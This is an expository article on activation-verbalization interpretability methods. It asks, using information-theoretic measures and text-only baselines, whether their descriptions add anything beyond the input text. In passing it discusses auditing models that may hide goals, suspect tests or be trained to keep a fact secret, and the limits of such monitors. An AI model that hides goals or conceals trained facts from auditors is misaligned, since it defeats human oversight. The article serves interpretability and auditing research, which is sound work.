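# Do Natural-Language Descriptions of Neural Activations Say More Than the Text Being Read?

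## Activations, the models that describe them, and four kinds of information

Activation verbalization is a family of interpretability methods that translate a language model's internal state into English. A language model processes text by computing activations, long vectors of numbers that nobody can read directly. Verbalization passes an activation from the model under study, called the target model, to a verbalizer, a language model that is often a copy of the target. The verbalizer then describes the activation or answers a question about it. Researchers hope to learn what the target model knows, plans or conceals. But an activation also carries much of the text that the target model has processed, so a fluent description may only restate that text.

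In an early example from *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, the words "Diana, Princess of Wales". They took the activation at the last word from successive layers and had the same model describe each one. For layers 1 and 2, the model's description was "Country in the United Kingdom". By layer 4 it described a royal title, and at layer 6 it described Diana herself, with her dates, her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work.

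A reader who already has those four words learns little from any one of these descriptions. The first defines the word "Wales". The last is much richer, but anyone who knows who Diana was could have written it from the text alone, and so could Vicuna. Comparing the descriptions across layers, however, shows that around the sixth layer, a description of the whole name becomes recoverable from the position of "Wales". This is a modest finding about how the model processes a name, and neither the text nor any single description contains it.

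### What an activation holds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position. At every position the model keeps one vector, and a stack of layers updates it in turn. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write the computation as

$$h^0 = Ex, \qquad \hat h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}), \qquad h^{\ell} = \hat h^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h^{\ell}).$$

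Here $x$ is the sequence of tokens, $E$ turns each token into a starting vector, and every layer $\ell$ has an attention block and a feed-forward block (the MLP). Attention builds a representation of each token that takes its context into account, and the feed-forward block transforms that representation further, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, put it. Both blocks only ever add to what is already there. Unrolled, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is therefore a running sum:

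$$h_i^{\ell} = e_i + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(a_i^{k} + m_i^{k}\right),$$

where $e_i$ is the starting vector of the token itself, $a_i^k$ is what attention adds at layer $k$ and $m_i^k$ is what the feed-forward block adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and "activation" below means its value at one position and one layer.

The sum shows why an activation is a mixture. The term $e_i$ depends only on the current token and stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The attention terms add information from earlier positions. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's vector, so that vector must contain the information needed for the prediction. Later positions can also use information from this position through attention, so its activation may include preparation for output many tokens ahead.

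The proportions change with depth. Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the Diana procedure on 400 names, half famous and half obscure, and compared the descriptions with Wikipedia's. The match improved over roughly the first five layers and then slowly declined, though they suspect that the patching procedure causes part of the decline. In another experiment they tried to extract attributes, such as a country's currency, from the activation at the country's name. Their method mostly did at least as well as a trained classifier, and nearly all the cases where it did worse were in later layers. They take this to mean that activations shift towards next-token prediction with depth. A trained verbalizer may fare differently from *Patchscopes*, which needs no training. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compares six depths of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and reports a mild advantage for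 middle-to-late layers. But its layer scores measure overlap with a reference answer, so they cannot show which part of the mixture the verbalizer used.

Token position matters at least as much. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated a description for each of the 4.7 million tokens in a set of transcripts and had a judge model decide whether it concerned the threat an auditor would be looking for. On three of their four datasets, only 1.3% to 30% of positions yielded a relevant description. One dataset contained prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in a message to divert the model from its task. Positions inside the planted words yielded a relevant description 13 to 66 times as often as positions outside them. The descriptions therefore track what is at the position, but restating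 nearby text would produce the same pattern, because the planted words are in the transcript.

### How a verbalizer produces a description

Patchscopes requires no training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the target model on the text and store the activation at the chosen position and layer.
2. If necessary, transform it, for instance with a learned linear map when the verbalizer is a different model.
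3. Start the verbalizer on a second prompt that contains a placeholder token, and stop at a chosen layer.
4. Overwrite the vector at the placeholder with the stored activation, then let the verbalizer finish its computation and generate text.

The second prompt determines what the model is asked about the activation. For Diana, it listed a few names, each followed by a short description, and ended with the placeholder, so continuing the pattern meant describing whatever the placeholder now held. Continuing a prompt such as "The capital of X is" means giving a single attribute instead.

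After the patch the verbalizer has no access to the original text, so anything specific to that text must have come through the vector. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the patch can add information, so a correct output does not prove that the activation contained all the information in it. Diana's dates may have been in the activation at "Wales", or the activation may have held little more than her name and the remaining layers of Vicuna may have supplied the rest.

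SelfIE, which appeared at about the same time, works in much the same way but phrases the prompt as a request. The placeholder stands where a user's message would be, and the reply already begins with a promise to summarise that message. In their main experiments on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, Chen and colleagues used five placeholders in a row and overwrote them all at layer 3. They noticed that the model tends to run on. If it produces "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held only "Mount Everest", with the rest following from the words already written. To separate the two they score each word $t_i$ of the description by

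$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}),$$

the probability of the word with the activation $h$ in place minus its probability without it, given the prompt $I$ and the description so far. Words that merely continue the sentence should score near zero. This is a useful check on the verbalizer's own additions, but it does not separate restatement from insight: a word that just names the current token depends heavily on the activation and will score high.

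An untrained verbalizer has never received mid-layer activations as input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, counts this mismatch as a weakness of Patchscopes-style methods and presents LatentQA as a remedy. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tune the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. A commercial language model first writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions about it and the correct answers. The target model then processes a conversation under that instruction, and the verbalizer learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations. Some training examples include only the activations from the user's message, or from the message and the reply, so the verbalizer has to find traces of the instruction in positions that come after it.

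Two features of LatentQA's design affect what its answers can show. First, it passes the activations of a whole sequence to the verbalizer, whereas Patchscopes and SelfIE pass the activation of a single token, so its verbalizer has far more of the text to work with. Second, the correct answers used in training come from a model that is given the instruction, so every one of them could have been worked out from the text. The trained verbalizer may still generalise to facts that are not in the text, but its training did not require this.

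An activation oracle is a verbalizer of the LatentQA type with a broader training diet. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build a prompt from the number of the layer, one placeholder per activation and a question in ordinary language. They add the activation to the placeholder's vector and do not overwrite it, because overwriting made the vectors grow too large in training. After the oracle's second layer, the vector $h_i$ at placeholder $i$ becomes

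$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert},$$

so that the injected activation $v_i$ contributes its direction and always has the same length as the vector it joins. The training set has about a million examples of three types. The first is the LatentQA data. The second turns seven classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. In the third the oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and must produce the 1 to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

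This last task needs no labels, so any text can serve as training data, and the broader mixture improved results on most of the tests that Karvonen and colleagues ran. The task also trains oracles to recover text from activations. An oracle with that skill can reconstruct the passage around an activation and then answer the question as any reader of the passage would. Torrielli and colleagues call this text inversion and describe it as the usual objection to methods of this kind. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Karvonen, agree in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. They also list hallucination and vagueness as problems, and their revised training improved capability only marginally.

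*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which pair the verbalizer with a second model, the reconstructor, that has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original.

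All these methods describe particular activations on a particular text. Automated feature labeling instead gives each neuron or learned feature a single fixed description, usually based on the passages that activate it most.

### Four kinds of information

Accurate descriptions can contain different kinds of information, and the kind matters more here than the accuracy. *Local token content* is what a reader can get from the token at the position and the few tokens before it. *Context content* is what a reader can get or infer from the whole text the target model has processed. It includes local token content and inferences that need general knowledge, such as the year of Diana's death.

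*Privileged information* is information about the target model that its internals reveal but that can't be learned from the input text or by prompting the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) brought the term from philosophy to this debate in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* *Functional information* is information about what the model computes, plans or will output because of an activation.

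One sentence can illustrate all four kinds of information. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on an invented biography of a woman named Alice, which says she comes from Portugal, and has also trained the model never to disclose this. The model now processes "Alice finished her coffee and closed the window", and a verbalizer describes the activation at "window". "Part of a building" is local token content. "A woman at the end of a break indoors" goes beyond the token, but anyone with the sentence could have written it. "Alice is Portuguese" is privileged, since neither the sentence nor a direct question to the model would reveal it. Privileged information need not be functional. If the model next produces a full stop, and would have done so with every trace of Portugal removed from the activation, then the fact was present but played no part in that output. "A full stop comes next"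 may be functional, in that it describes exactly what the activation causes, but it isn't privileged, because any competent language model would predict the same from the text.

A reader cannot tell from a description's wording which kind of information it contains. In an example from Li and colleagues, the input names a person, Alice, but does not state her country of origin. The verbalizer could produce the same description by reading the country from the target model's activations, or by recovering only the name and answering from its own knowledge of Alice.

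Anthropic raises a related worry about its own activation oracles. A target model may have registered several clues about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle whose training included guessing demographics might draw that conclusion itself. Its answer would be true of the user and based on information in the activations, but it would misdescribe what the target model believes.

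Functional claims need evidence from the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. A person could guess that rhyme from the carrot, but the line doesn't show that this activation was steering the model towards it. To test that, the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and made the corresponding change to the activation. The rhyme changed in roughly half of the attempts.

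These distinctions matter in practice because anyone who can extract activations from a model almost always has the text that produced them. Li and colleagues argue that a description covering only the input is of doubtful value for interpretability, because "we already have access to this". The descriptions also take a lot of compute to produce. Torrielli and colleagues report that the released NLA verbalizers generate about 130 tokens for each activation, and a transcript under audit has hundreds or thousands of positions. Summarizing the transcript by giving it directly to a language model would take less compute.

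Context content can show that a piece of the input is still recoverable at a given layer and position, which the text alone cannot show. But for most questions that people bring to these tools, such as whether a model is hiding a goal or suspects a test, a description is useful only to the extent that it adds information for someone who already knows the text. An auditor who treats a restated transcript as separate evidence about the model counts the same evidence twice. Information theory can precisely define how much information a description adds to the text.

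## How to measure what a description adds to the text

By the standard definition of information, a description of an activation adds nothing to the text. Information theory measures uncertainty about an unknown $Y$ by its entropy $H(Y)$, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information $I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces that uncertainty, and the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of the field, states that no computation on $X$ can increase it:

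$$I(Y; f(X)) \le I(Y; X).$$

With fixed weights, the target model computes an activation $h$ only from the preceding tokens $S$, and the verbalizer computes the description $D$ from $h$. Someone with the text, the weights of both models, and unlimited time could work out $h$ and $D$, so $I(Y; D \mid S) = 0$. Sampling the verbalizer's words at random only adds noise. The result holds for any $Y$, including facts about the target model such as its next output.

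Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. They showed that for BERT, an early language model, the inequality also runs the other way. Sentences are countable and possible vectors are uncountable, so two sentences will almost certainly never share the same vectors, and an unlimited reader could map the vectors back to the sentence. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, although the proof ignores the finite precision of real computers. They concluded that a perfect probe provides insight into language but not into the representation. It would measure how much the rest of the sentence helps in classifying a word, and the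 result would be the same for any model that preserves the sentence.

The argument is valid, but no actual reader of descriptions meets its assumptions. Readers have limited computation and don't know what the weights store. Either limit means that a description can be informative.

The simpler limit is on the reader's knowledge. If the reader is uncertain about the weights, $Y$ and $D$ can both depend on them, and $I(Y; D \mid S)$ can be positive. For example, the sentence about Alice's coffee does not reveal whether fine-tuning taught the model that she is Portuguese, but a description that depends on the fine-tuned weights might. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) formalizes this. A forward pass consists of the weights, the input and the computation, and a monitor's evidence settles a claim if the claim is true of every forward pass that could have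 produced that evidence. A monitor who reads the transcript plus something else can therefore outperform a transcript reader only on claims the transcript doesn't settle. A monitor who reads activations without the transcript may do worse than the transcript reader, because an activation can lose details of the input.

### Information for a reader with limits

We need a different definition of information when computation is limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the cipher. But they are useless to anyone who can't break it. Decrypting them makes that information usable, though Shannon's measure shows no increase.

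Their definition specifies the reader as a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, the predictive family. Each predictor $f$ takes an observation $x$ and assigns probabilities to the possible values of $Y$. The entropy of $Y$ for this reader is the lowest average loss that any member of the family reaches:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right].$$

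The loss on one case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct value. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$, is the reduction in this loss from seeing $X$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The family must allow its predictors to ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's. For smaller families the data-processing inequality fails, as it should, because processing can make information easier to use. With $t$ as the decryption algorithm and $\mathcal{V}$ as a class of ordinary language-processing programs, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y)$ is large while $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$ is close to zero.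 A verbalizer can similarly turn an unreadable vector into a readable sentence.

In practice, researchers choose a family of predictors, train one on part of the data and measure its loss on the rest. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such estimates, which tightens as the sample grows and loosens as the family becomes more complex. Researchers may overfit the sample if they choose a very flexible family, or miss the relationship if they choose a very simple one.

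The definition still assumes a reader who has found the best predictor in the family. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, drop that assumption. Their reader has prior beliefs and a finite number of examples, and new information can make such a reader's predictions worse. For example, suppose that $X$ and $Y$ each take one of two equally likely values and are unrelated, but the reader initially believes that they match with probability 2/3. Seeing $X$ then raises the reader's expected loss on $Y$ from 1 bit to about 1.08 bits. An auditor who trusts a confabulating verbalizer's descriptions is in the same position. With enough labelled examples the reader learns to discount the false signal, and Pimentel and Cotterell prove that their measure then converges to usable information, but an auditor may have only a handful of cases where the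 truth about the model is known.

A set of descriptions can add information on average and still mislead on a particular transcript. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates the framework and points out that the information in a single observation, unlike the average, can be negative, which means the predictor would have done better on that case without the observation.

### Conditioning on what the reader already has

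Usable information measures how much a description carries. To measure how much it adds to the text, the comparison must include the text. Training one predictor on the description and another on the text, then subtracting one score from the other, can give the wrong answer, as *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows. For example, a representation might encode a word's part of speech only when the word is used in an unusual way. It would then add information that the word alone doesn't provide. But most words are used in their usual way, so a predictor with only the word would beat one with only the representation, and subtracting the word's score from the representation's would give a negative number.

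Their remedy is to give the baseline to both predictors. For a baseline $B$ and a description $D$, the gain is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(D \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, D).$$

One predictor receives the baseline and the description. The other receives the baseline and a constant in place of the description, so that both inputs have the same form. Because both predictors have the baseline, the description's score does not depend on whether it repeats the baseline.

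The two calculations gave different results for part-of-speech information in real models. Hewitt and colleagues measured this information in the two contextual layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model, with the model's context-free word vectors as the baseline. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper. Conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve such layers, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditioning, which gives the word vectors to both predictors, showed that only the part already available from the word fades, and the part that depends on context persists into much deeper layers. For sentiment and the names of people and places, conditioning made no difference.

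*REV* (2022) uses the same method, conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information, to score free-text rationales, the English explanations that a model writes for its answers. Many of these are vacuous, meaning they support the answer without adding any reason for it. Testing whether a rationale helps predict the answer can't catch them, because a rationale that only repeats the answer predicts it perfectly. A description that repeats the token at its position is vacuous in the same way, and can score well on any label that the token predicts.

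The gain depends on the baseline, and each choice of baseline answers a different question:

- **The token at the position.** A positive gain means that the description contains more than the token, though the extra content may come from the word before it.
- **A window of text,** say the last twenty tokens. A gain over the window excludes restatement of the nearby text, but the description may still be repeating an instruction from the start of the conversation.
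- **The full context.** A gain over everything the target model has processed is the only one of the three that suggests privileged information, and even then only if the predictor reads the context well.

The gain usually shrinks as the baseline grows, because more of the description becomes redundant. But it can also rise. For example, the description "the pronoun refers to the second name" is useful only to someone who can see the names as well as the pronoun.

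The measured gain also depends on how the baseline encodes the text. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with two baselines that contain only the identity of the word. One was fastText, a set of word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text, and the other used word vectors that started out random and were learned during the experiment. On Turkish parts of speech, BERT's measured gain was 0.52 bits over the random-start vectors and −0.13 bits over fastText. The true gain can't be negative, and they attribute the negative result to the difficulty of training the predictors on finite data. But the two baselines differ by 0.65 bits even though they encode the same word. A weak text baseline can therefore make a description look informative when it only presents the text in a more convenient form.

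Some useful baselines use no words from the text. Torrielli and colleagues looked for signals that pick out the positions worth describing, and compared each signal with two predictors that are trivial to compute. One used only the position's place in the transcript and the transcript's length. The other added the chat role, the segment and the place within the segment. Both were simple regressions, fitted on four fifths of the transcripts and scored on the remaining fifth, with no transcript divided between the two sets. This separation matters for text baselines too, because neighbouring positions share most of their context. If they fall on both sides of the split, a predictor can score well by recognising the transcript.

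### Control labels, shuffles and swaps

A predictor's score can also come from memorising which label goes with which word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by training probes on meaningless labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, drawn at roughly the frequencies of the 45 real tags, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict such a label only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

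On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real tags, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the real tags hardly changed, while accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6%. Much of the larger network's accuracy on random tags therefore came from its capacity to memorise.

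Control tasks can also change the comparison between two representations. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's advantage came from word identity, which is easier to decode from that layer. The later result from conditional probing fits that suggestion, because the gap halved once both predictors had the word.

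Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solver of a control task is a look-up table, and that remembering words is a legitimate part of knowing a language. On their view, choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a different problem. Its probe, which uses a language model as the classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, the probe's selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had ranked the same probe the most selective. The paper traces the contradiction to the mistaken assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels, when in fact the label depends on the word and the representation contains the word.

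This is a flaw in the method for probes, but it makes the control label useful for descriptions. The control score measures how easily a predictor can recover the token from the description, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. As with probes, they assign each token type a random label, train the predictor to predict that label from the descriptions, and compare its score with the score on the real label.

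A low control score means the predictor didn't get a high real score by identifying the exact token and recalling its usual label. But the predictor may still have used coarser information about the token. A description that mentions "a number" or "a verb" can predict many real labels and no random ones, because random labels are assigned without regard to such groups. A high control score shows that the description reveals the token's identity, but it may contain other information too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly cautions that low selectivity in a probe leaves open whether the probe relied on spurious features or on the property of interest.

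Another control shuffles the descriptions and keeps the labels fixed. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls for a probe. With descriptions, what the control can show depends on how far they are moved. Shuffling them across the whole dataset breaks every link between a description and its position, so the remaining score reflects only the frequencies of the labels. Beating that score rules out very little, since descriptions that only restate their text would do so easily. Denamganaï found that descriptions from one NLA reliably matched their own conversation while barely favouring a true claim over a false one. Shuffling within a single text is stricter. It preserves topic and style, so a drop in the score shows that the descriptions carry something specific to their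 positions, though this may be no more than the token there.

To rule out the token as an explanation, the shuffle must be restricted to positions with the same token. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design to control for position instead. Its probes predict whether patching a particular hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks the link between labels and individual states. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher area under the ROC curve (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) than this control, by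 an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. All 50 probes beat the control, so they detected more than position. The same shuffle within each token type shows whether descriptions distinguish between occurrences of the same token.

A matched-token swap does this with pairs of positions chosen so that the token is the same but its function differs. For example, the opening lines of two couplets might both end in "it" and a line break, but the model ends the next line with "rabbit" in one poem and "habit" in the other. A predictor reads the description at each line break and chooses between the two rhymes. Researchers then swap the descriptions. If the descriptions contain only local token content, the swap changes nothing. If the predictor now chooses the wrong rhymes, the descriptions must contain something that differs between the two positions.

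The swap does not rule out that the description's content comes from the text, because the two opening lines differ and a reader might guess the rhymes from them. Using identical text would remove that difference, but the same model would then produce the same activation both times. Researchers would have to keep the text the same and change the model, for instance by fine-tuning two copies on different facts.

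### An invented example

The numbers here are made up to show how the measures fit together. A target model refuses half of the requests in a test set, so the label "refuses" has an entropy of 1.00 bit. A verbalizer describes one activation from each conversation, taken just before the reply. Researchers then train predictors from one family on different inputs:

| Input to the predictor | Loss (bits) | Reduction from 1.00 |
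|---|---|---|
| Text window | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Description | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Text window and description | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a reader who already has the window, adding the description lowers the loss from 0.60 to 0.50, a gain of 0.10 bits. On its own, the description seems to carry 0.45 bits, more than the window, but 0.35 of those bits duplicate what the window provides. Subtracting the loss with only the description from the loss with only the window (0.60 minus 0.55) would give 0.05 bits. This understates what the description adds, because it also subtracts the information that only the window contains. A loss of 0.60 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 66% in a typical case, and a loss of 0.50 to about 71%.

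The 0.10 bits could be information about the model or information from earlier in the conversation. Suppose that a predictor with the full context reaches 0.48 with or without the description. Then the description probably repeated something from earlier in the text, such as a system prompt that forbids the topic. It would help someone who could see only the window, but not an auditor with the transcript.

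Suppose the researchers also train a more flexible predictor on the descriptions alone, and it predicts refusals with 90% accuracy. They then train it to predict a control label instead, a random yes or no assigned to each token type, and it reaches 88%, where guessing would reach 50%. If the predictor is always right when it can identify the token and right half the time otherwise, it must be identifying the token in about three quarters of cases. The descriptions evidently contain token identity, but the selectivity is only two points, so the 90% accuracy is not evidence that they contain anything more.

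The descriptions may still contain more than the token, because the control score doesn't measure how well the token predicts refusal. Perhaps the token doesn't predict refusal at all, and the descriptions contain both the token and a separate sign of the coming refusal. The window includes the token, so the descriptions' 0.10-bit gain over the window can't come from token identity if the window predictor made full use of it. Shuffling descriptions among positions with the same token would test that assumption.

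### How far the answer depends on the reader

All these quantities depend on the family of predictors used, and researchers disagree about how to choose one. Hewitt and Liang favour restricted probes. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate probe available, since a weaker one only gives a looser estimate of the information present. Hewitt and colleagues decline to name a correct family and treat the choice as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property. Enlarging the family can lower both entropies in the gain but never raise them, so the gain itself can rise or fall. In the invented example, a predictor that is right 90% of the time on an evenly split label can reach a loss of 0.47 bits by stating 90% confidence every time. The first family reached only 0.55 from the same descriptions, so repeating the experiment with the flexible predictor would change the losses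 and perhaps the gain.

For descriptions, the greater risk is a text reader that is too weak. A verbalizer is a large language model, so it can condense a long conversation into a sentence, which a small classifier can't do. If such a classifier reads the conversation in one condition and the description in the other, the verbalizer's summarising counts as a gain, just as decryption does in Xu and colleagues' example. The description does help that classifier, but a summary written from the transcript might have helped it as much. A fair baseline therefore gives the text to a model as capable as the verbalizer and has that model either answer the question itself or write a competing description for the classifier. Li and colleagues used the same model as verbalizer and text reader, and with only the text it matched or beat the verbalization methods on average.

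A very capable text reader creates the opposite problem, because it may infer things that the target model never computed. Suppose the target model reads a detective story and the label is the murderer's name. A strong reader works out the name from the clues, but the target model may have missed it or settled on the wrong suspect. A description that accurately reports the wrong suspect would score no better than the text alone, and the text reader's correct answer would not be evidence of what the target model computed.

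Part of the remedy is to define the label by the target model's behaviour, in this case whom it will accuse, rather than by the facts of the story. But capable models often behave alike, so a strong reader may also predict the accusation from the text. The gain would then be close to zero even for a description that correctly reports what the activation contains. Zero gain means that the description is redundant for that reader, not that it is false. Li and colleagues make the related point that a benchmark a text reader can solve can test whether the target model has discarded information about its input, but not whether it has added knowledge of its own.

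A positive gain over the full context is stronger evidence, because it means the description contained something a capable reader of the text had missed. That could be a fact stored in the weights or a conclusion the reader failed to draw. In either case, the gain doesn't show that the target model uses the information, since a predictor can use anything correlated with the label.

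## Tests that give the reader text instead of activations

Researchers can test a verbalizer by giving a language model the text that the target model processed, instead of the activations, and asking it the same questions. They then compare its score with the verbalizer's. Li and colleagues did this with questions that earlier work had used to evaluate Patchscopes and LatentQA.

### Answering from the text alone

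The questions belong to a task called feature extraction. Each example has a subject, a relation and an object, such as the United States, its currency and the dollar. The target model processes a text fragment that mentions the subject, such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". The verbalizer receives activations from that fragment along with a prompt, such as "The official currency of", and must supply the object. The text reader gets the same prompt and the fragment itself.

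Li and colleagues ran the test on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. In each comparison, the target model, the verbalizer and the text reader all started as copies of the same model, so none had more general knowledge than the others. Each reader could write up to 20 tokens, and its answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere. The verbalizers' scores are averages over activations from layers 1 to 15.

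Patchscopes had an extra advantage under this rule. It can patch an activation into any of the verbalizer's layers, and each choice produces a different output. Llama has 32 layers, so Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question and needed only one to be correct, while LatentQA had a single attempt.

These are the results for Llama:

| Relation | Examples | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
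| Country to currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food to country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete to position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete to sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product to company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star to constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average of the six | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On Ministral the averages were 0.61 for LatentQA, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for text alone.

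The tie on Llama depends on giving each relation equal weight, although one has 36 examples and another has 1,344. If every example counts equally, LatentQA leads by about 0.71 to 0.66, because it did better on the two athlete relations, which make up two thirds of the data. On Ministral the text reader leads either way, by about 0.69 to 0.66 with that weighting. LatentQA therefore has no consistent advantage across the two models, but these results don't show that the text reader is always as good.

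The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. Li and colleagues first ran the Llama tests in parallel on separate processors and got an average of 0.38. When they repeated the runs one after another, the average rose to 0.49. That is still well below the text reader's score, but small differences between Patchscopes and other methods mean little if running the tests one after another instead of in parallel can change the Patchscopes score by 0.11.

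### From activation to text to answer

A text reader's success does not explain how a verbalizer gets its answers. One possibility is text inversion, and Li and colleagues tested whether it would work by building it explicitly:

1. They trained an inverter, a language model that reconstructs text from activations, on 8.8 million passages from a web search dataset. The activations came from layer 15.
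2. They ran the inverter on activations from the feature-extraction fragments, which it had not seen in training.
3. They gave the recovered text and the question to a model that received no activations.

Given activations from every token position, the same input LatentQA receives, the inverter recovered the fragments almost word for word. Its BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, was 95. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered questions from the recovered text about as accurately as from the original. It matched or beat LatentQA on four relations but did worse on the two about athletes, scoring 0.58 against LatentQA's 0.66 on playing positions and 0.76 against 0.84 on sports.

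The inverter probably did not cause that shortfall, because the text reader scored almost the same on those relations when given the original text. Li and colleagues suggest that the 20-token limit penalises a chat model, which may run out of room before it reaches the answer. But they also fine-tuned an answering model on LatentQA's questions, with text in place of activations. This should have taught it to answer in LatentQA's style, yet it did worse on both athlete relations, scoring 0.52 and 0.39. So LatentQA's lead on athletes may have another cause. The target model may have already worked out the sport or position, making it easier to get from the activations than from the name in the text.

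Recovering text from one activation is much harder. An inverter based on T5-Base, an older model, reached a BLEU score of 13, and one based on Llama reached 6. The recovered text often kept the original's structure but got the names wrong. For example, a fragment about a team moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. Answers based on T5-Base's reconstructions still beat Patchscopes on currencies (0.44 to 0.31) and companies (0.39 to 0.32), and did about as well on foods. They did much worse on positions (0.21 to 0.41), sports (0.49 to 0.73) and constellations (0.05 to 0.28).

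Part of this gap comes from Patchscopes' many attempts. Li and colleagues also ran it with a single source layer and a single place to patch, which is closer to what the inverter had. Its scores then fell to between 0.06 and 0.16. The reconstructions did better on five of the six relations and trailed by one point on constellations. But this comparison can't show whether the full Patchscopes procedure succeeds because it gets more guesses or because it finds information at other layers.

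Later work has made answering from reconstructed text more effective. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained an inverter to reconstruct passages of up to 64 tokens from the last token's activation. The inverter then wrote eight candidate texts for each activation, and further training favoured the candidates from which another model could answer questions about the original passage. In the final test, a separate model answered questions from the reconstruction alone. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this pipeline scored 0.61, or 0.62 when the inverter was a smaller model from another family. On the same questions, activation oracles scored 0.42 and LatentQA scored 0.48.

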